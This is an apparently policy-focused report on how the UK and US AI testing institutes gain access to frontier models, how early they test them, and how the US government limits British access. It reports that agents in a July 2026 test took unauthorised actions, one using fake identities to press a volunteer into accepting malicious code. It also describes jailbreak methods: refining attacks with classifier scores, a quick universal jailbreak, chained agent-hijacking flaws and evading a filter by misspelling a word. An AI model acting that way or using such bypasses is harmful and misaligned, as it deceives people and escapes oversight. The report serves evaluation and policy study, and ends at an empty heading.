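Anthropic gave both institutes similarly deep access to its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers received models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. The unprotected models also showed them what a fully harmful answer looks like, which helped them judge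 whether a jailbreak had produced one or only a vague imitation.

Anthropic also let the testers see the classifiers' scores. An attacker can use a score to see whether the latest change brought a failed attack closer to succeeding, which is hard to learn from a filter that only blocks or allows requests. Anthropic also shared descriptions of how its safeguards worked, lists of known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules, which it said let testers concentrate on promising targets instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". During critical phases the teams were in touch every day.

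CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, seems to have needed much less access. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system fitted together, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws, which it at first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

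The institutes said little about their access. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long and confirms "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does not describe CAISI's access. So most of what the public knows about the depth of these tests comes from the companies that granted the access. Both companies' posts list what the company shared, and neither mentions a request that the company turned down.

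### The access stated for AISI's 2026 tests

UK AISI was more forthcoming about its hacking tests in 2026, partly because one of them went wrong. In the July test mentioned above, the developers' cyber classifiers were off and the agents had open internet access. OpenAI confirmed both conditions for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI wrote that, as a trusted testing partner, it can disable these classifiers to measure a model's underlying abilities. AISI did not state in its summary whether its testers could read the models' full reasoning. That reasoning could help answer one of the questions AISI left open, which is how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

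In September AISI published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks that nobody had asked for, this time entirely in simulation. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off for these tests too, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

The table below compares the access that companies and testers described in their announcements. It includes METR, which is not a government body, because METR itemised what OpenAI provided.

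| Test | Safeguards reduced or off | Full reasoning | Fine-tuning or weights | Internal documents or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Yes, including helpful-only versions | Yes for the safety monitors; not stated for the main models | Not stated | Yes |
| AISI and CAISI on Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Yes, including helpful-only versions | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
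| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AISI's hacking test, July 2026 | Cyber classifiers off | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Yes, a railfree version | Yes | Not listed | Questionnaire answers and a setup guide |

"Not stated" leaves open whether the tester had the access, so a reader of the announcement cannot use the result as if the tester did.

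### One model, two biology reports

Suppose two institutes test the same model for biological risk, using the same 100 open-ended questions about laboratory work with viruses. The numbers are invented. The first institute uses the public product, which refuses 70 questions and answers 18 of the other 30 correctly. The second uses a version with all safeguards off, which answers 62 correctly.

The first institute has learned little about what the model could do without its safeguards. The model might have answered none or all of the 70 refused questions correctly, so its true score could be anywhere from 18 to 88. It could be even higher, because the safeguards may have made some of the 12 wrong answers deliberately vague. The second institute has a much better measure of ability, but it knows nothing about how the model would respond to customers.

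| Sentence | May the institute with the public product write it? | May the institute with safeguards off write it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The product correctly answered 18 of our 100 questions when we asked directly." | Yes | No, it never used the product |
| "The product refused 70 of our questions." | Yes | No |
| "Without safeguards, the model correctly answered 62 of our 100 questions." | No | Yes |
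| "The model cannot do better than 62." | No | No, better prompts or tools might raise the score |
| "The safeguards would stop a determined attacker." | No, it tried no jailbreaks | No, there were no safeguards to attack |
| "The model would enable a beginner to make a biological weapon." | No | No, it tested answers, not beginners |

To show that a model helps people carry out a dangerous task better than existing tools do, an institute would need what UK AISI calls a human uplift study. Researchers give people a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, then compare those who have the model's help with those who have only existing tools, such as internet search. These studies take a long time, and AISI does not consider them practical for every area of concern. Deeper access to the model would not replace them, because they measure what people manage to do with its answers.

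The two institutes could learn more by combining their results. If both tested the same version with the same tools, the gap between 18 and 62 would suggest that the safeguards held back correct answers to about 44 questions. If one tested an earlier checkpoint, part of the gap might come from changes to the model instead.

SecureBio avoided that problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by testing a version that it understood to represent the launch model, along with a railfree version of the same checkpoint. It still had to rely on being told which checkpoint that was. The model scored about 54 percent on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test when it ran without Codex, OpenAI's software for letting the model work with tools. As with the invented scores, readers need to know the configuration before comparing that figure with others.

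### The argument that queries are not enough

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Testers who can only send prompts and read the answers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the ones they choose reflect their assumptions about where the danger lies. A model might behave well on every prompt that an English-speaking chemist thinks of but badly on the same questions in another language.

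According to Hurel and colleagues' summary, Casper and colleagues also argued that black-box testers may misidentify what caused an output because they don't know how the system works. For instance, a tester might see a product refuse a string of questions about a virus and conclude that the model had learned to avoid the subject. The real cause might be a separate filter that reacts to one word, so misspelling that word would get the question through. With a document describing the filter, the tester could find this out in minutes. Casper and colleagues concluded that rigorous audits may need white-box access to the model, along with information about how the developer built and trained it.

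The 2025 collaborations support much of this. OpenAI said that non-public tools and information made AISI's attacks more efficient and exposed failures that would have been much harder for outsiders to find. Anthropic said that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. Both companies had an interest in making the partnerships sound deep, but their examples are specific enough to be credible. Still, they credited access to documents, scores and safeguards that could be switched on and off, and neither mentioned model weights. The evidence that testers need more than query access is therefore stronger than the evidence that they need full access.

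CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent complicates Casper's argument. The team attacked a released product, with some earlier knowledge of its structure, and found a serious problem. A successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable, and access to the system's internals would not make that proof more convincing. Casper's argument is much stronger when testers find nothing, because a black-box tester who reports no dangerous behaviour may simply have asked the wrong questions.

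Deep access can also make tests less realistic. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would have neither the inside information nor the protection from bans that AISI had. A weakness that testers can find only by reading a monitor's private reasoning is worth fixing, but it is less urgent than one that any customer could find. This is a reason to report how much access an attack required, but it is a weak argument against deep access, because thieves or company insiders could see more than customers do, and inside knowledge can leak.

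Later researchers have mostly asked how much access testers need for each purpose, rather than whether they need more than queries, and have not settled the question. Miles Brundage and colleagues found no consensus in 2026 on what minimum access for outside evaluators means. Edward Kembery, Ben Bucknall and Morgan Simpson argued in 2024 for balancing sufficient access against the risks of managing it badly. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". This includes access to internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate, but the code does not define appropriate access.

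Better access would not solve every problem, because even an institute that held a model's weights would need to know what to look for in them. In 2024 AISI thought that the science of testing was too immature to certify any system as safe, and that its own methods were far from showing the most a model could do.

### Why developers limit access

The most serious reason to restrict access to a model's weights is the risk of theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copy. In early 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and its full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Each additional person or computer with access to a model's weights increases the risk of a leak.

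Trade secrets are a broader concern, because a rival can gain a lot without the weights. Documents about training methods and data could help it build a similar model. It could also train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models through ordinary access to their interface. A model's full reasoning is presumably more useful for distillation than its final answers, which would help explain why companies guard it.

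Staff time receives less attention, but the 2025 posts give some idea of how much is needed. OpenAI did bespoke work to give AISI deeper access, built custom versions for particular tests, met the testers about once a week and sorted through their reports. The engineers who can do this are often the ones the company needs to prepare the model for release. A small developer might be unable to collaborate this way even if it had nothing to hide.

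UK AISI's July 2026 incident added a different worry, that a powerful model might do damage from inside a tester's own system. One agent created fake identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The attempt failed, and AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and it admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. A developer could reasonably ask for better controls before supplying the next model with its filters off.

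These reasons are all genuine, but they can also serve as excuses. A company that would prefer testers not to find something embarrassing can cite security, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether that is the real reason. Companies that face similar threats have adopted very different policies. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that some major developers embraced transparency while others gave outsiders almost no access to their unreleased models.

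### RUSI's proposals for secure access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops in late 2025 and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. They considered private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators, so their conclusions apply to AISI and CAISI only by analogy. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues say the paper does not necessarily represent Google's views, but Google, as a developer, has an interest in how people describe the risks of access.

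Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. They rate permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous, because someone could remove safety controls or plant a hidden flaw. Being able to read the weights carries a high risk of theft. Ordinary queries are among the least risky kinds of access overall, though they rate the contribution of queries to jailbreaks as high and to model theft, through distillation, as medium. Companies already accept those risks from millions of customers. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and there are few public incident records to check them against.

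Their remedies are mostly standard practice in computer security. To protect weights, they suggest environments that block file exports and secure enclaves, which are areas of a computer that shield data even from the rest of the machine. Testers could run an analysis and take away the results but not the model. Access would expire automatically, testers would log in with physical security keys, and developers would limit each interface to the agreed task. Both sides would vet staff, review logs of test sessions and agree on how to report breaches. The contract could also protect testers from legal liability for good-faith research.

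Some of these measures would cause problems for a government. Session logs could show a developer exactly what officials are worried about, even when their questions are classified. An interface confined to an agreed task makes it harder for testers to follow up unexpected findings, which are often the most valuable. Hurel and colleagues recognise part of this problem and ask developers to restrict what testers can extract but not what they can evaluate. Government institutes may be able to offer other assurances, such as security-cleared staff and secure buildings. The proposals do little to reduce the work for a developer's staff, and a secure enclave would probably add to it at first.

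Perhaps the most useful proposal for an institute, and the easiest to carry out, comes from Hurel and colleagues, who want developers, evaluators and policymakers to adopt common terms for access and agree in advance which kinds of test need which kinds of access. An institute preparing a biology test could then cite that standard when asking for a helpful-only version. If the company supplied only the public product, the institute could state in its report that the access fell short of the standard, and readers would know not to treat 18 correct answers as the limit of what the model could do.

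## When access comes, and how often it has come late

Deep access does little good if it starts the day before a launch. Testers need time to run their tests, and the company needs time to act on what they find. Public statements about early testing rarely include enough dates to show whether either side had enough time.

### What "pre-deployment" means

A test is pre-deployment if it takes place before any customer or outside partner can use the model for their own work, whether the test starts six months before release or the evening before.

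An outsider would need five dates to judge whether a test came early enough: the end of training, when the company stops adjusting the model, at least for now; first internal use, when employees start working with it; delivery, when the institute can begin its own tests; the decision to release, when executives commit to a launch; and public release, when customers get the model.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and gives it to its own engineers on 10 March. AISI gets it on 20 April, executives approve the launch on 27 April, and the model is released to customers on 1 May. The company can truthfully say that AISI had the model for 11 days before release. But AISI had it for only seven days before executives approved the launch, and the company's engineers had already been using it for 41 days when AISI got access.

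Whether seven days is enough depends partly on what the testers find. If they find a way round a filter, engineers may be able to block it within hours. If the model itself has learned something dangerous, the company may have to train it further, which could take weeks, or cancel the launch. After 27 April the company has probably told customers about the launch and reserved computing capacity, so a delay becomes more expensive every day. Findings that arrive after the launch can still improve a closed model's filters, which run on the company's computers, but they are too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

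Long internal use matters because a model can do damage before it has any customers. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face involved two models that OpenAI was testing, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. A government test just before a public launch can easily miss this period of internal use. In 2024, UK AISI thought a more sophisticated approach would test models at several points, such as when a model in training overtook the best existing ones and after a major update.

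Public release is also often spread over weeks. Some cybersecurity customers got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, other paying customers were due to get it later, and users of the free version were not due to get it at all. Deployment began when the first cybersecurity customers got the model, but a company that dated deployment from the general launch could call a test pre-deployment even if selected customers had already been using the model for weeks.

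It is unclear when AISI began testing Astra. In August OpenAI was already assessing the model in-house and could not rule out that it had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that a Cabinet Office spokesperson said in September that AISI had tested Astra "only last week", before its public release. The spokesperson could have been referring to the end of the work, so AISI may have started much earlier. If it did not, OpenAI had been studying Astra for weeks before the institute began.

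### What fits into a testing window

In October 2024 UK AISI described three levels of testing. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting the results. Standard tests, which add manual work and some attacks by experts, take one to two weeks. The most intensive tests can take several weeks. A worrying result at one level leads to tests at the next, so testers need the longest access to the most worrying models. In the hypothetical timeline above, AISI would have struggled to report the results of even a light test before executives made their decision.

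Before a model arrives, the institute designs and reviews its tests and drafts the form of the report. This saves days of work but doesn't shorten the time the tests take to run. The institute also chose early on to rely on automated tests, partly because it often gets only "a short window of time" with a model, as Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours in a cyber test that AISI published in December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If a developer offered AISI five days (120 hours) with such a model, AISI could complete two consecutive runs of that length, but a third would finish at about 128 hours. The full 30 days that the American framework allows would fit 16 consecutive runs. Speed varies a lot between models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took only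 15.4 hours, so five days would fit seven of them.

Two runs are far too few. If the model failed both, its true success rate could still be as high as 78 percent, by the same calculation that gives 26 percent after ten failures. Testers can get more runs by starting several at once. The table assumes every run takes exactly 42.6 hours.

| Runs at the same time | Runs finished in five days | Highest plausible success rate if all of them fail |
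|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 78 percent |
| 3 | 6 | 39 percent |
| 6 | 12 | 22 percent |
| 12 | 24 | 12 percent |

Half of all runs take longer than the median, so some of the second batch might miss the deadline. Runs also break down. AISI lost one of its 12 GPT-6 Astra runs to an infrastructure problem, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

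Money is a minor obstacle. AISI put the median cost of a successful GPT-6 Astra run at $429, so 12 would cost about $5,100. Computing capacity is harder to get. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), or nearly 5 million an hour. Twelve such runs at once would use about 57 million an hour, on a model that the developer may not yet have set up to serve customers. The developer would have to raise the institute's usage limits, reserve computers for it, and leave the checkpoint unchanged until the last run ended. AISI would need 12 copies of its practice network and a way to monitor them all.

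Mistakes also waste more work when runs happen in parallel. In the December test, a misconfigured router gave the models more access to the simulated network than AISI had intended. Testers who notice such an error after one run can correct it before the next, but if 12 runs start together, all 12 have the same flaw. Repeating them would take the testers to roughly hour 85 of the 120, leaving about a day and a half to check the results, write them up and discuss them with the developer.

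A testing window that was long enough in 2024 may be too short now. The AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as cyber tests typically allow. A test that stops early may miss abilities that the model would have shown later.

### Why an early checkpoint may not stand for the released model

A developer can give testers more time by sending them an earlier checkpoint, but it may then keep training the model. The released version may be able to do things that the tested version could not. The developer may also change what the model refuses to do, its filters or the tools it can use.

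AISI saw this with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on 7 April 2026. Before deployment, AISI tested a checkpoint on a simulated attack against a company network, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which succeeded in six of ten, according to its report *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

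The improvement from three to six could be luck. Two equally capable versions, tried ten times each, would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Testers would need roughly 40 attempts with each version to distinguish reliably between success rates of 30 and 60 percent. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because earlier models had all failed there. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic's partners also received the newer version. Anyone who relied on AISI's first results would have underestimated the model those partners had.

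Safeguards can change even faster than a model's abilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version held up. AISI had access early enough for OpenAI to respond to the findings, but customers could not infer from AISI's involvement that the fixes worked.

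Testers could gain time by doing most of their work on what UK AISI called "proxy" models, earlier versions that closely resemble the final one. The institute was considering this in 2024, but it regarded how close the resemblance must be as an open scientific question. Testers could reasonably run the long tests on an early checkpoint, repeat a sample of them on the release version, and repeat the rest if the scores differed by more than chance could explain. The Mythos figures show the weakness of this plan, because a sample of ten attempts could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. The developer would also have to stop changing the model for the last few days before launch, when its engineers may be rushing to fix things.

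### How to tell whether a company broke a commitment

A missing or late test shows that a company broke a promise only if it is clear that the company made one, to whom, which model it covered, and by what date the company had to act. Critics sometimes treat any missing or late test as a broken promise without establishing all of this. If any of these points is unclear, the company may still have behaved badly, but the evidence does not show that it broke its word.

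It also matters whether the access was late or only the publication. Testers who get access late have too little time, so customers may get a model with a flaw that a longer test would have found. When only the publication is late, outsiders have to wait for findings that the developer may have had for weeks and acted on. The publication date alone doesn't show which happened, because a system card published on launch day can contain half-finished results from a test that started too late, while a report published a month after launch can describe a test that finished in good time.

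### The disputed cases of 2024 and 2025

The best-known accusation came from Politico in April 2024. According to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with AISI before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without letting AISI test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, seemed to be explaining this rather than denying it when he told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

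In November 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading companies would work together on testing new models before their release. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* added that leading AI companies had agreed to partner with the institute. In that sentence it named only Google DeepMind, which, according to Politico, was also the only company that had given early access.

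Claude 3 was a new model, so the promise of access "before release" applied to it, though a single day's access would have been enough. But Sunak, not Anthropic, announced that promise, and no published text from that time seems to commit Anthropic to showing AISI its next model. Politico's report is therefore good evidence that Sunak had overstated what he had secured, but weaker evidence that Anthropic broke a commitment. To make the same charge against OpenAI or Meta, a critic would also have to name a model that the company released in those months without showing it to AISI.

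Politico may have missed some tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, but didn't list the models. It gives each test a code name and restricts the details to staff who need them. A company that had shared an unannounced model would have found it awkward to correct Politico in public. In any case, Anthropic's position soon changed, and it gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing the model in June 2024.

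The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a clearer promise of access in memoranda they signed with the American institute that August. Anthropic had kept the name of its June model for the upgraded version, so it could have argued that this was an update and not a major new model, but it gave the institutes access anyway. Both companies seem to have kept their promise, though they had made it to the American institute, and the British institute took part as its partner.

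The institutes published both reports after the models were released. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report followed on 18 December. Early customers therefore had no government report to consult. The institutes had tested both models before deployment, so only publication was late, not access. The dates do not show how long before launch the companies received the findings, which would matter more for safety.

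In March 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" release, but it did not publish its account of the model's safety tests until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model.

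Google had made this promise itself, to the governments at the Seoul summit and, in effect, to the public. The promise covered models like Gemini 2.5 Pro, because calling a model "experimental" makes little difference to its risks once anyone can use it. But the Seoul text set no deadline for publishing test results, so the parliamentarians had a good case that Google had neglected the purpose of its promise, but a weaker one that it had published late.

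Google's reply did not settle the question of access either, because AISI may have examined the model only after the March release. Even if it did, the Seoul text gave AISI no right to an earlier test. Google DeepMind did provide early access to a later model, Gemini 3, according to a parliamentary question of January 2026 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### xAI and Meta

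The same question covered whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI equivalent access to their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters. In March another questioner asked what the government knew about AISI's assessment of xAI's Grok. Narayan gave the same reply and cited commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

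Apart from Politico's report about Meta, no public record seems to show Meta or xAI giving AISI early access to a particular model or refusing it. Neither company seems to have clarified this. Both signed the Seoul commitments, but those named no model or date. xAI's later agreement with CAISI is with the American government, so it doesn't show whether AISI got access.

By staying silent, the government protects a company that refuses access as much as one that grants it. This is a particular problem with Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, because Meta cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded if testers find problems late.

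### The position in July 2026

Ministers said more when they could speak about several companies at once. In May 2026 Narayan told MPs that AISI had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). "Engaged" could mean anything from a meeting to a full test. In June the government told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

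Narayan gave a fuller account on 8 July, in evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-deployment access to closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Charlie Maynard, a committee member, asked whether he meant all the models or some of them. Narayan did not know about the first generation, but said that among recent models AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" from those companies. He did not define "core" or mention xAI or Meta.

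Maynard first claimed, wrongly, that AISI was not testing any of these models. He then gave two better examples, noting that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5 and that a compressed testing window had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed the suggestion that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models. He pointed out that its work appeared in the companies' system cards, and he offered to send the committee details of a "pretty full set of evaluations".

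Both men could be right, because AISI could have tested every core model from three companies and still run out of time on some of them. Narayan did not say how long the testers spent with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later in the session he said Britain got "a first look at the models well before deployment". If that was the usual practice, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seem to have been exceptions.

Decent evidence suggests that access often comes early enough to be useful. The government has said that AISI has tested over 30 models and that its findings have led to changes before deployment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. In a March 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan named OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that had fixed vulnerabilities before release. The government is describing its own institute, but its account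 fits what the two companies wrote about their work with AISI in 2025.

Outsiders can't calculate how often access has come late. For most of the 30 or more models, neither the developer nor AISI seems to have published the delivery date or the date of the decision to release. The known problems, from Claude 3 to Fable 5, could be nearly all the late cases or a small share of them. Developers could publish the five dates in each system card at little commercial cost, since the model is no longer secret by then. They might be less willing to reveal how long their own staff had been using it.

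Narayan defended the voluntary system by pointing to its results. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had pre-deployment access because of a law, whereas AISI got it by being good at testing. But he called Britain's access "very tenuous" and did not rule out legislation. Five days later the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a British regulator with the power to compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

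A law would need to be more precise than the promises of 2023 and 2024. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) noted that a law would have to specify whether tests covered only the base model or also an agent with its tools, credentials and permissions. It would also need to set a deadline for providing access, which Britain's published memoranda with the companies lack, and specify which later changes to the model required another test.

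## The American government's say over British access

AISI can test an American model before its release only if the developer agrees to share it and, in practice, the US government allows the developer to do so. Hardly anyone paid attention to the need for the government's permission until June 2026, when the Trump administration cut off all foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's newest models.

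Britain would lose a lot if either the developer or the American government refused it access. Eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, ministers warned business leaders in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that AISI had tested the model and found it substantially more capable at cyber offence than earlier ones. Anthropic had given the model only to selected partners, so a government without early access could not have bought a subscription to test it.

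### The June restrictions on Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. The company sold Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. AISI had access to both before release.

On 12 June the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department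 had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

This export control restricted who could use a model, even if the model never left the company's computers. That matters to AISI because its testers mostly work over a network. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic's description of the order mentions no exemption for allied governments, so AISI's British staff presumably lost access as well.

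The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this mattered little because every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

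According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the original safeguards, even though CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, had acted because of a supposed weakness in them. However, Anthropic had reason to give the most flattering account of CAISI's opinion.

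The department eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). His use of "approve" was striking because President Trump had signed an executive order four weeks earlier that ruled out compulsory approval before release.

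Anthropic published four commitments to the US government on the same day. It promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide teams and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry. None of the commitments mentions AISI or any other foreign institute.

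According to the AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* (2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter about the deal that Anthropic had agreed to work with the authorities on security protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and that the Commerce Department reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

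Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, but when the legal controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. It was still coordinating with the government over access for other partners, including foreign ones, so Washington kept some say over who could use the model even after lifting its order. AISI had Mythos 5 again by 25 July, because it used the model in its hacking test that month. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the test's 19 unauthorised actions, according to eWEEK.

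### Mythos 5.1 and the de Zoete letter

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only, and AISI did not test it beforehand. Anthropic had also released Claude 3 in 2024 without giving AISI early access, according to Politico, although ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described the Mythos 5.1 release as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The missed evaluation in 2026 was more surprising because Anthropic had by then been sharing its models with AISI for two years.

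Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It added that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. It did not say who had decided on the restriction, and ITPro got no answer when it asked.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote about the matter that month to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Relations between the institute and the committee were already strained. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that a request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne did not mention Mythos 5.1 in the letter.

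De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". This confirms that AISI did not have it, but he was only repeating the company's announcement and gave no reason. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that he stressed AISI was in daily conversation with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that he also said AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. This was a more modest claim than that of Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who had told the Business and Trade Committee in July that AISI had access to "all the core frontier models".

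### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Nobody has explained the decision on the record. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times that it pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. But at about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, which it would have been unlikely to do if the whole industry were becoming protectionist. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported a related British fear that only the American government would end up reviewing frontier models.

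A better explanation is that the US government wanted AISI to wait. Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the US government, which it would have had less reason to do if it had decided on the restriction alone. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order in September had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. That is hard to reconcile with the model's release on September 1. Either the government told Anthropic what it wanted earlier, or Anthropic held the model back before anyone formally asked.

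Anthropic also had more reason than OpenAI to be cautious. The June order had led it to switch off its best models for every customer, and the Commerce Department had reserved the right to restrict it again. Anthropic might have held Mythos 5.1 back to avoid another dispute, without any specific request. That is a guess, but it would explain why the two companies behaved differently. ITPro noted that AISI had recently published a critical account of Mythos 5's behaviour, though it did not connect this with Anthropic's decision.

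Washington's wishes probably played a large part. The evidence is Anthropic's wording, the events of June and later accounts from unnamed officials.

### The September request

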